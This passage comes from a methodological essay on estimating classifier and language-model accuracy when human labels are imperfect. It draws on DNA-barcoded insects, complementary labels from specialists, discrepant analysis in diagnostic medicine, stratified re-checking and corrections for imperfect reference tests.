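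The likely explanation is that users stopped at the genus when a photograph was difficult. Arbor assumes that the chance of a genus-only label depends on the species, not on the photograph. With real labels, it may have partly learned to recognize bad photographs instead of unfamiliar species. Mohammad and Younis suggest this explanation but do not test it directly.

The experiment also shows how validation can go wrong. Developers usually try several settings and keep the one that does best on labeled images they have held back. Here are the results for four values of *q*:

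| Value of *q* | Accuracy on labeled species | Unlabeled species recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 72.4% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 72.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 73.2% | 3% |

Choosing *q* by accuracy on validation images with species labels led to a value of 0.9. Compared with a *q* of 0, this raised accuracy on the labeled species by two percentage points, but the classifier almost completely lost the ability to recognize the other species. The validation images could not reveal this loss because none showed an unlabeled species.

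More labels of the same kind would not determine the right value of *q*. Mohammad and Younis prove that such labels can rule out values that are too high but never values that are too low, because the missing names could always belong to species that nobody labels. Their final test is also limited to photographs with a species name that iNaturalist users agreed on, so photographs that users could not identify to species appear in training but not in the test.

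A second channel can fill this gap if researchers keep the specimens. They should sequence a random sample of those with genus-only labels, report the classifier's accuracy on them separately, and average the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. In the example, accuracy is 85% on the 60% of specimens with species labels and 47.5% on the 40% with genus labels, which gives the correct overall accuracy of 70%. Researchers should also choose training settings using specimens from both groups.

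### Genetic groups without names

When DNA clearly separates a specimen from every named species in the library, how to score the answers depends on how complete the library is.

If the library has reliable barcodes for every named species in the genus, the specimen probably belongs to an unnamed species. An expert who stopped at the genus gave the best possible answer and deserves full credit, while a classifier that named a species made an error. Many classifiers cannot avoid this error because they must choose from a fixed list. When Mohammad and Younis removed a class entirely, including its coarse labels, even Arbor never stopped at the correct broader group for images of that class. It labeled 38–74% of them as a specific class it had been trained on.

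Sometimes one accepted name covers several genetic groups, as with the European earwig. Researchers can report separately whether the classifier tells the groups apart, but they should not count the accepted name as an error. They should set scoring rules like this before seeing any answers, since each rule favors either those who give a coarse label or those who guess a finer one.

Genetic groups can also help train a model without any names. Gong and colleagues trained their model to match each insect's photograph with its barcode. For photographs of species absent from the named training data, it then identified the species correctly 45.1% of the time. Training on photographs and names instead gave 33.6%. Training with both barcodes and names gave 45.0%, so adding names did not improve species accuracy once the model had barcodes. But a model trained on barcodes may treat two species with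 identical barcodes as one. For such species, barcodes are no longer an independent check on the model.

If the library lacks some species in the genus, the specimen may belong to one of the missing species. Researchers can then score most answers only at the genus level, although the barcode may still rule out some species.

### Labels that rule out a class

A complementary label rules out one class for an item without identifying the correct one. People can often provide such a label when they cannot give the full answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from complementary labels, even if no single person could answer all the questions.

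Their method needs a task with K possible classes and one specialist for each class. It has four steps:

1. For each item, choose one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask whether the item belongs to that specialist's class. "Yes" gives an ordinary label and "no" gives a complementary label.
3. Among the items with complementary labels, calculate *q*, now meaning the share on which the model avoided the class that the specialist ruled out.
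4. Estimate the model's accuracy as (K − 1)*q* − (K − 2).

The formula corrects for lucky escapes. A model that gives the right class always avoids the ruled-out class. A model that gives a wrong class hits the ruled-out one only once in K − 1 times, because the specialist was chosen at random. If the model's true accuracy is A, then the expected value of *q* is:

*q* = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate in step 4. With four classes and a *q* of 95%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. The model chose the ruled-out class on 5% of items, which implies that it was wrong on about 15%.

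Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies random variation. With *n* complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/*n*, while with *n* ordinary labels it is A(1 − A)/*n*. To replace one ordinary label without losing precision, researchers therefore need this many complementary labels:

1 + (K − 2)/A

With four classes and 85% accuracy, it takes about 3.4 complementary labels to replace one ordinary label. Three hundred complementary labels would give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 300 ordinary ones. The number needed grows quickly with the number of classes. With 100 species at the same accuracy, it would take 116 complementary labels to replace one ordinary label, so the method is much better suited to choosing among a few broad groups than among many species.

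Researchers can use the "yes" answers too. Yin and colleagues calculate one estimate from the ordinary labels and another from the complementary labels, then average them, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. If 400 items go to four specialists, about 100 will produce ordinary labels and 300 will produce complementary ones. For a model with 85% accuracy, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 190 ordinary labels.

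#### Experiments on language models

Yin and colleagues tested the formulas on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), medical examinations (MedQA) and advanced science (GPQA). For mathematics problems (MATH), they used the older GPT-4.1-nano, which either answered directly or worked through the problem first. The table gives estimates averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run.

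| Test | Options | Accuracy on all questions | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH, direct answers | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
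| MATH, with reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

(Each estimate in the two middle columns used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimates added K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one.)

The complementary labels gave reasonable averages, but individual estimates varied widely. Estimates from ordinary labels alone were on average 1.9 points from the full-test accuracy, and adding complementary labels reduced this to 1.4. This is a modest gain for three to nine times as many extra labels, though it could be worthwhile if ordinary labels are very hard to obtain.

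The method did worst when there were many classes and the model was usually wrong. On 496 Japanese company reports from 16 industries, the model's accuracy was 19.4% when measured with ordinary labels. The estimate from complementary labels was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of more than 16 points. At an accuracy of about 20%, it takes 71 complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label.

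Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, tried different ways of organizing a language model's work and favored those that scored well on 88 to 120 validation questions. The resulting systems beat manually designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts. The researchers compared the raw *q* with the corrected accuracy as scores and reported the better result. On medical abstracts, ADAS reached 67.8% with the corrected score and 61.6% with the raw one, but on GPQA the raw score did better, with 47.2% against 42.4%. Both scores rank systems in the same order on the same labels, so these differences probably come from chance or from how the search programs respond to the size of the numbers.

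No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the complementary labels from the answer keys, so the routing was always random and the labels were always correct. The results confirm that the formulas work under those conditions, but the conditions may not hold with real specialists.

#### Random routing and wrong rejections

Hospitals have good reason not to send patients to specialists at random, but non-random assignment can bias the accuracy estimate in either direction. Suppose a model with four options is right 85% of the time. If each item goes to the specialist for the most tempting wrong answer, and the model chooses that answer whenever it is wrong, *q* will be 85% and the estimated accuracy only 55%. If each item instead goes to the specialist for an implausible answer that the model never chooses, the estimate will be 100%. Researchers therefore have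 to pick the specialist at random themselves and keep to that choice, even when the question seems pointless to the specialist.

The method also assumes that specialists never reject an item that belongs to their own class. Suppose they do so 2% of the time, and researchers route 4,000 items among four specialists. About 1,000 items reach the right specialist, who wrongly rejects 20 of them. The other 3,000 reach the wrong specialist, who correctly rejects them. A perfect model will choose the "ruled-out" class on the 20 wrongly rejected items, so *q* is 3,000 out of 3,020, or 99.3%, and the model's estimated accuracy is 98%. The estimate for a model with 85% accuracy falls to 83.4%.

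An error rate of 2% among the rejections themselves would lower the score more. A perfect model would score 94% with four classes and only 82% with ten. It therefore matters whether "2%" refers to the items in a specialist's own class or to everything the specialist rejects.

Wrong acceptances affect the ordinary labels instead. If the specialists also accept 2% of the 3,000 items that belong elsewhere, they add 60 wrong labels to 980 correct ones. A perfect model would then score only 94.2% on the ordinary labels.

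These errors limit a perfect model's score, just as errors in ordinary human labels do. Errors that the model shares with a specialist raise its score. If a cardiologist wrongly rules out an unusual heart disease and the model also calls it something else, the model gets credit for a wrong answer because it avoided the ruled-out class. A model trained on cardiologists' past diagnoses could easily repeat their mistakes in this way.

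Allowing specialists to answer "not sure" would prevent some wrong rejections, but they would probably give that answer on the harder items. Dropping those items would make the model look more accurate than it is, just as dropping genus-only labels does. Yin and colleagues leave uncertain answers, biased answers and overlapping specialties to future work, and point to existing methods for noisy or biased complementary labels.

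Researchers can measure how often a specialist wrongly rejects an item by secretly including items whose class an independent channel has already established. For example, they could ask a beetle specialist about unusual beetles that DNA had identified. The test items should include difficult specimens, because a specialist who recognizes every typical beetle may still reject many unusual ones.

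## Choosing which items to check, and how many

Even a reliable second channel can mislead researchers about a classifier if they check the wrong items, and they can seldom check every item. A barcode costs only a few pounds, but BIOSCAN-5M contains about five million insects, and a specialist's dissection costs much more. Some results take a long time, such as a later illness that settles a doubtful diagnosis. Other checks destroy the specimen, as when Pozzobon and colleagues dissolved whole fish larvae to get enough DNA.

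Researchers therefore check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This works if they select items at random and know each item's probability of selection. The probabilities can differ, but none can be zero, because a sample gives no information about items that had no chance of being selected.

### Doubtful and important items

Suppose a model identifies 10,000 insects and reports low confidence for 1,000 of them. It correctly identifies 60% of those and 95% of the other 9,000, so its true accuracy is 91.5%. A team that sequences only low-confidence insects will measure about 60% accuracy. A team that sequences 200 insects from each group will find about 120 right answers in the low-confidence group and 190 in the other, or 77.5% overall.

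The second team can correct its figure. Each low-confidence insect it sequenced represents five insects, and each of the others represents 45:

(120 × 5 + 190 × 45) ÷ 10,000 = 91.5%

In general, the weight of each checked item is one divided by its probability of selection. Weighting cannot correct the first team's estimate, because 9,000 of the insects had no chance of selection.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on language models, whose stated confidence is often far too high. On one test with images, the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy reached 59.6 points. The weighting still works in such cases because it uses confidence only to sort answers into groups.

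How researchers divide the checks between groups matters more. Choi and colleagues took 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions with known answers, on which GPT-5.5 scored 80.54%, and repeatedly estimated that score from 200 of the answers. The typical error was 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of checks and 2.46 points when larger groups got more. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal division was worse than ignoring confidence because it put too many checks in small groups, which hardly affect the overall score.

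Researchers also tend to check the items that matter most. If a customs laboratory sequences only the caterpillars that a classifier calls pests, it learns how many alarms are false but not how many pests the classifier missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of scans for cancer that has spread from the esophagus. Doctors can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but without one they don't know where to take tissue.

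If doctors verify some of the negative results too, an early correction by Begg and Greenes can help. It assumes that unverified patients have the disease as often as verified patients with the same test result. The correction uses the same weighting as the insect example, except that researchers infer the probabilities afterward instead of setting them. It fails if doctors also chose whom to verify based on something they did not record, and de Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from the data whether this happened.

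### Re-checking only the disagreements

A common shortcut is to compare the model with the human labels and send only the disagreements to the second channel. This seems efficient, since at least one of the two must be wrong on each of those items. But it treats every agreement as correct. Here is what happens in a two-class task where the model and the human are each right 90% of the time:

| Result | Share of items | How the shortcut counts it |
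|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85% | Both right |
| Only the model right | 5% | Only the model right |
| Only the human right | 5% | Only the human right |
| Both wrong | 5% | Both right |

After the re-check, the model and the human both score 95%. The second channel made no mistakes, but it was never used to check the items that both the model and the human got wrong.

In this example, the shortcut gives a worse estimate than the model's original agreement with the labels. That agreement was 90%, which happens to equal the model's true accuracy because the two kinds of error in the score cancel out. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss would also have given 95%, since about half the tosses would favor the model.

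#### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They adopted it because new tests that copied a microbe's DNA seemed to find infections that the older method of growing the microbe in a laboratory had missed. Hadgu criticized the practice in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), when many researchers were applying it to DNA tests for chlamydia.

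The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against calculating a new test's accuracy from results that were revised by rechecking only its disagreements with an old test. It illustrates the bias with 220 invented patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong about seven of those. A perfect third test is then used on the nine disagreements and matches the new test on eight. Revising the old results accordingly raises the new test's agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but its true accuracy is 96.4%.

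The distortion is larger for sensitivity, the share of infected patients whom the test detects. The new test detects 44 of the 51 infected patients, or 86.3%, but the revised results give 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. The revised calculation omits six of the seven infected patients the new test missed, because the old test missed them too.

Researchers have disputed whether resolving disagreements between the two tests is at least better than using the old test's results unchanged. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that either method can give the more accurate estimate. Errors in the old test can push the new test's apparent accuracy up or down, while resolving disagreements can only push it up.

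Researchers have continued to use discrepant analysis despite the criticism. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) list several applications in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, although they say the method is typically not recommended. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports that re-checking disagreements raised a DNA test's measured specificity, the share of uninfected patients it correctly cleared, from 88.6% to 93.6%. The share of its positive results that counted as correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of this improvement may be real, but nobody can tell how much without also checking agreements.

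The third test may also be biased toward the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviewed four studies that used PCR to settle disagreements between a PCR-based test and older methods. When only the new test had found a microbe, the second PCR generally agreed with it, as the reviewers had expected because the two methods are so similar.

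A sound alternative is to investigate the disagreements and report the findings without changing the main figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* did this for a test of fluid from infected joints.

#### Human and machine text coding

Researchers who use language models to classify texts have recently run into the same problem. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined texts on which a model disagreed with the human annotators. GPT-4o disagreed with them on 31 texts, and the annotators were wrong on 13. Correcting these labels would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. The paper calls that conclusion premature, because the annotators and the model might have made the same mistakes on texts where they agreed, but it speculates that such cases are very rare or nonexistent.

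*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some support for this guess. It sorted texts by whether two people had classified them the same way, then compared language models' classifications with a third person's. The models agreed with the third person much less often on texts that the first two had classified differently. Items on which everybody agrees are therefore probably easier on average.

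Agreements far outnumber disagreements, so even a low error rate among the agreements can add up to many errors. In the two-class example, the model is wrong on half of the disagreements and 5.6% of the agreements, yet each group contains the same number of its errors. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 169 texts. If both were wrong on 5% of those, its true accuracy would be about 87%, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

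The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* demonstrates both biases with a simulation of 100 documents. The simulated model found 77% of the relevant documents, but appeared to find only 63% when judged by labels from imperfect human coders. Correcting the labels where the coders and the model disagreed raised the apparent figure to 79%. This is a single random draw, so it is weak evidence of how large the two biases usually are.

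Selective re-checking can also make people look worse than they are. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, an expert re-annotated a subset focused on disagreements, and the new labels became the reference. Measured against these labels, the original annotators had often missed about half of the cases in which a label applied. They had probably missed a smaller share in the whole collection, since errors are more likely among disagreements.

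In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias in conversations with language models, annotators revisited only their disagreements with an AI judge and often found the judge's label acceptable. They could see the judge's label and reasons, which may have swayed them. The paper presents this result as a supplement and keeps the original labels for its main measure of agreement.

### Checking some of the agreements

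Researchers can correct this by also sending a random share of the agreements to the second channel. Suppose the two-class example has 1,000 items, of which 900 are agreements. Researchers check all 100 disagreements and 180 randomly chosen agreements. They can expect to find about ten agreements on which the model and the human labelers were both wrong. Because they checked one in five agreements, they multiply the ten by five to estimate 50 shared errors, and the model's estimated accuracy falls from 95% to the correct 90%.

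The 280 checks give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the model's accuracy on these 1,000 items, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. The advantage over simple random sampling is larger when disagreements are common or researchers want to estimate sensitivity. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, an old test and a new one disagree on 800 of 3,000 specimens. They divide the specimens into four groups by the two tests' results and apply a perfect third test to 200 from each group. The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points, although it appeared to be 90% with the old test as the reference. They calculate that a simple random sample would have needed about 1,450 uses of the third test instead of 800.

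When several people have labeled each item, researchers can treat the items those people disagreed on as another group and check more of them. But they should still check some items on which all the labelers and the model agreed.

### Items without a result

Sometimes the second channel gives no result, as when PCR failed for 12 of the fish larvae in Ko and colleagues' test. Leaving such items out is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to how hard the items are to classify, which is rarely true. A tiny or decayed insect yields less DNA and makes a poor photograph, so the model is probably less accurate on the items that drop out.

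Medical samples can also run out. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disagreements between tests of spinal fluid and could not resolve 34, five because too little fluid remained. In another study of the same product, *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, seven of 21 disputed samples had too little fluid for another test. The researchers used the original result for those seven, which assumes it was right even though it was in doubt.

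A safer method is to calculate the model's accuracy twice, first counting all the missing items as correct and then counting them all as wrong. Suppose researchers choose 500 specimens at random and DNA testing identifies 450, of which the model got 405 right, or 90%. Counting the other 50 as wrong gives 405 out of 500, or 81%, and counting them as correct gives 455 out of 500, or 91%. The gap between the two figures equals the share of missing results, and sampling adds further uncertainty.

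The FDA suggests a similar approach for equivocal test results, which researchers can count as positive in one analysis and as negative in another. *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) argues that researchers should also distinguish equivocal results from invalid ones. This distinction matters for DNA because an ambiguous barcode can still rule out some species, while a failed PCR gives no information about the species.

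These bounds are useful only when few results are missing. If researchers check 200 of 8,000 items and treat all the others as missing, the bounds are 97.5 points apart. Selecting the 200 items at random lets them infer more about the rest.

Filling the gaps with a different kind of check can create a new bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow may safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who could were supposed to get only a phone call about a week later, but 181 patients in the second group had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on those 181 patients' results put the test's reliability in ruling out fractures below the desired 97%. The published figure, which mixed the two checks, was higher than the corrected one. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results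 separately for each kind of check. If a taxonomist identifies the specimens that DNA could not, those identifications should also have their own line in the table.

### Comparing the model and the human on the same items

To find out whether a model is more accurate than a human, researchers should test both on the same items. Suppose DNA identifies 400 randomly chosen specimens, with these results:

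| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 320 | 40 |
| **Model wrong** | 16 | 24 |

The model is right on 360 specimens (90%) and the human on 336 (84%). The difference of six points comes entirely from the 56 specimens on which exactly one of them was right. If *b* is the number only the model got right, *c* the number only the human got right and *n* the total:

difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

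standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Here the standard error is √(56 − 1.44) ÷ 400, or 1.85 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.4 to 9.6 points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a result could be due to chance. If the model and the human were equally accurate, they would be equally likely to be the one that was right on each of the 56 specimens. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 16 would then occur about twice in a thousand tries. *Comparison of two commercial broth microdilution panels for multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria* used this test to see whether one of two laboratory products reported antibiotic resistance more often than the other.

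Testing the model and the human on separate samples wastes effort, because either may get an easier sample by luck. With a separate set of 400 specimens for each, the same scores would give an interval of about 1.4 to 10.6 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1,300 specimens in total.

In a paired comparison, re-checking only the disagreements is legitimate if researchers want only the difference between the model's and the human's scores. When both gave the same name, they are either both right or both wrong, so sequencing those items would not change the difference. The FDA guidance warns that resolving disagreements cannot show how much better one test is. This remains true of each test's sensitivity and of the ratio between their error rates, but not of the difference. In the guidance's example, the new test made one error and the old one eight among the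 disagreements, while the true totals were eight and 15, a difference of seven in both cases.

Missing results matter less here for the same reason. Suppose the researchers had chosen 420 specimens and DNA had failed for 20. If the model and the human gave the same name for 14 of those, only the other six could affect the comparison. The model's lead would be 4.3 points if the human were right on all six and 7.1 points if the model were, so the model stays ahead in this sample either way.

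### How many items

The sample size for a paired comparison depends mainly on two quantities: the difference researchers want to detect, δ, and the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right, *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need approximately:

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² ÷ δ²

| Only the model right | Only the human right | Difference | Items needed | Of these, exactly one right |
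|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 points | about 300 | about 42 |
| 8% | 6% | 2 points | about 2,750 | about 385 |
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | about 780 | about 31 |

The last two rows have the same difference but require very different sample sizes. In the last row, when only one of the model and the labeler is right, it is usually the model, so a few dozen items are enough to show a pattern. In the second row, the split is nearly even, so distinguishing it from chance takes hundreds of items.

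Researchers can estimate *d* before they sequence anything. They already know how often the model and the human disagree, and *d* cannot be larger than that rate. Using the rate in place of *d* gives a cautious sample size. They should then add enough specimens to make up for those on which the channel is likely to fail, although this will not remove the bias those failures cause.

These formulas treat every item as separate evidence. Twenty photographs of one beetle, or 20 larvae from one brood, are likely to produce the same mistake 20 times. The FDA's formulas likewise assume one sample per patient. When items are clustered like this, researchers should choose whole clusters at random and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between clusters.

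### Combining checked and unchecked items

A checked sample is usually small, while a model can classify every item at little cost. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It takes the average prediction for all items and corrects it by the average error in the checked sample:

estimate = average prediction for all items + average of (true value − prediction) for checked items

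Suppose a model classifies 30% of 10,000 caterpillars as a pest species. Researchers sequence 500 at random and find that the model wrongly called 20 of them pests and missed 10 that were. The model therefore overcounted by 10 in 500, or two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 28%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 500 DNA results alone would also give 28%, but with a standard error of 2.0 points. Reducing that to 1.1 without the model's predictions would take about 1,200 more DNA checks.

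The gain depends on how good the predictions are. If the model were little better than guessing, subtracting its predictions would add noise and could make the estimate worse. Later versions of the method reduce this risk by giving weak predictions less weight. Choi and colleagues note, however, that researchers must estimate the weight from the checked items, which can add substantial uncertainty when few items are checked.

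The same method can estimate a model's accuracy by treating agreement with the human label as a rough prediction that the model is right. In the example where the model and the human are both 90% accurate, giving the human labels full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring them, because agreement is misleading on 10% of the items. The best weight, about 0.44, reduces the number of checks needed by only about a fifth, because labels that are no more accurate than the model are a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

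A related method, design-based supervised learning, allows for unequal probabilities of selection. Egami and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for social scientists who use language models to code texts. Each unchecked item keeps its prediction, and each checked item gets the value:

prediction + (true value − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

If the prediction is 0.8, the true value is 0 and the text had a 10% chance of being checked, the corrected value is −7.2. This makes no sense for a single text, but the corrected values are right on average because each checked text like this one also represents nine similar texts that nobody checked. Researchers can use the corrected values to estimate an overall share or to study how a characteristic varies between groups.

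Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to projects in which ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert reviews only part of it. They first use the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. The expert can concentrate on texts the annotators disagreed on but must also review some they agreed on.

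Simulations with 50,000 items tested how well each method recovered a known association between a label and another characteristic. The association appeared 41–85% too weak when estimated from the classifier's labels alone, one annotator's labels or the majority label of two annotators, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. With the corrections, the estimates were right on average and the intervals contained the true value 94–96% of the time.

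The annotators' labels helped less than the random sampling did. Adding them to the expert-reviewed items when correcting the classifier reduced the typical error by about 17% in the easiest scenario, 10% in a more realistic one and 1% in the hardest, where the annotators were unreliable and the expert reviewed few items. In a further test, on recognizing personal attacks in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, the reduction was about 15%.

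Both methods can make a good sample more informative, but neither can correct for a badly chosen one. Chew and Williams require researchers to know each item's probability of selection and advise recording it alongside the label. A team that re-checked whatever looked suspicious generally cannot work out these probabilities afterward. The corrections also treat the final check as the truth, so any systematic error by the expert or in the DNA library will remain in the corrected estimate.

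## Computing accuracy when the channel also errs

Errors in a DNA check distort a classifier's score just as errors in human labels do. Researchers who know the check's error rates can correct the score algebraically. If they don't know them, they can sometimes estimate the error rates of all the measurements together from how often the measurements agree. Most of these methods assume conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true label, an error in one measurement doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. When that assumption is false, the methods can give precise but wrong answers.

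### A channel with known error rates

Suppose researchers want to know a classifier's sensitivity to a pest species. They check N caterpillars with a DNA test, and they know the test's sensitivity, s, and specificity, t, from trials on specimens whose species was certain. They need to know how many of the caterpillars are pests and how many of those the classifier detected, but they cannot observe either number directly.

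The first number comes from the DNA results alone. If D caterpillars are pests, the DNA test should detect sD of them and raise (1 − t)(N − D) false alarms. Setting the sum equal to e, the number of positive DNA results, gives:

D = (e − (1 − t)N) ÷ (s + t − 1)

The second number comes from the g caterpillars that the classifier calls pests. If T of them really are pests, the DNA test should wrongly clear (1 − s)T of those and rightly clear t(g − T) of the others. Setting the sum equal to b, the number that the DNA test actually clears, gives:

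T = (tg − b) ÷ (s + t − 1)

The classifier's sensitivity is T ÷ D, and swapping the two classes gives its specificity. The second step requires conditional independence, meaning that the DNA test errs just as often where the classifier is wrong as where it is right.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares this correction, published by Staquet and colleagues, with an alternative by Brenner. One example is a cell test for precancerous changes in 261 people with HIV. The reference standard was a biopsy that, according to an earlier study, had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The cell test and the biopsy were both positive for 40 people and both negative for 177. Only the cell test was positive for 22 people, and only the biopsy was positive for another 22.

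If the biopsy is taken as the truth, the cell test detected 40 of 62 cases, or 65%. After correction, the number of real cases is (62 − 0.09 × 261) ÷ 0.65, or about 59, and the cell test detected (0.91 × 62 − 22) ÷ 0.65, or about 53, of them. This raises its sensitivity to 89% and its specificity from 89% to 96%. The two tests agreed on only 83% of the patients, but the corrected figures imply that the cell test classified about 94% of them correctly.

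This result depends heavily on the biopsy's assumed specificity. If it were 95% instead of 91%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%. If it were 87%, the formula would give an impossible 114%. The published 95% interval, from 79% to 95%, leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the corrected figure as a simple proportion of 62 patients.

Brenner's method lowered the sensitivity instead, from 65% to 50%. The formula, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues write it, converts a test's true sensitivity into the apparent sensitivity measured against an imperfect reference. Applying it to figures that already contain the biopsy's errors adds those errors again. In simulations with independent errors, Brenner's sensitivities and the uncorrected ones were more than ten percentage points too low, while those from the method of Staquet and colleagues were close to the truth. This held whether the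 reference was better or worse than the new test, although samples of more than 200 were advisable when the reference was worse.

Even the better method breaks down when one class is rare. It divides by the number of positive reference results beyond the expected false positives, which is close to zero when nearly all the positives are false. At 1% prevalence, the average estimated sensitivity in the simulations was in the trillions. Most species make up a small share of any insect sample, so the correction is risky for them unless the DNA test almost never gives a false positive.

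Both methods also failed when the tests tended to err on the same patients. In one simulated case, the new test classified 80% of patients correctly and the reference 90%, but both misclassified the same 7% of patients instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. At a prevalence of 30%, the correction gives a sensitivity of 101% for a test that actually detects 80% of cases.

### Estimating unknown error rates

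Often nobody knows the channel's error rates for the specimens at hand, and the results of two tests aren't enough to determine them. If each test has two possible answers, there are four combinations. The shares of specimens with each combination add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of pests and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Many different sets of error rates would therefore fit the same results perfectly.

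| Tests | Populations | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers use them on two populations with different shares of positives. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, set out the equations. They can be illustrated with two shipments of caterpillars:

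| | First shipment | Second shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Human says "pest" | 29% | 57% |
| DNA says "pest" | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| Both say "pest" | 16.9% | 50.1% |

From the first shipment to the second, the human's positive rate rises by 28 points and the DNA test's by 38.4. Let J be a test's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, counting the human as a test. Each rise equals that test's J multiplied by the difference in the share of pests between the shipments. The two tests are also both positive more often than they would be if their answers were unrelated. In the first shipment, unrelated answers would both be positive 29% × 21.2%, or 6.1%, of the time. The actual rate is 10.8 points higher, and in the second shipment the excess is 16.1 points. The excess equals p(1 − p) multiplied by both values of J, where p is the share of pests in the shipment.

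Dividing each excess by the product of the two rises cancels the error rates and leaves two equations for the two shares of pests, which are 20% and 60%. The human's sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70, and the DNA test's is 0.96. Putting these values back into the positive rates shows that sensitivity and specificity are both 85% for the human and both 98% for the DNA test.

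The equations have a second solution in which every "pest" is really a harmless caterpillar and both tests are usually wrong. Researchers exclude it by assuming that at least one test is better than chance. They also have to assume conditional independence and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The second assumption is doubtful if, say, one shipment contains younger caterpillars, which are harder to identify by eye. Researchers can't test either assumption with these data, because all six numbers are needed to solve for the six unknowns.

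With three tests, one population is enough. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the standard model for this case in 1979. It gives each labeler separate error rates and treats the true class of every item as unknown. Researchers usually fit it by repeating two calculations:

1. Start with a guess about each item's class, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates as if the guesses were right.
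3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each item, so that reliable labelers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

### A human, a model and DNA

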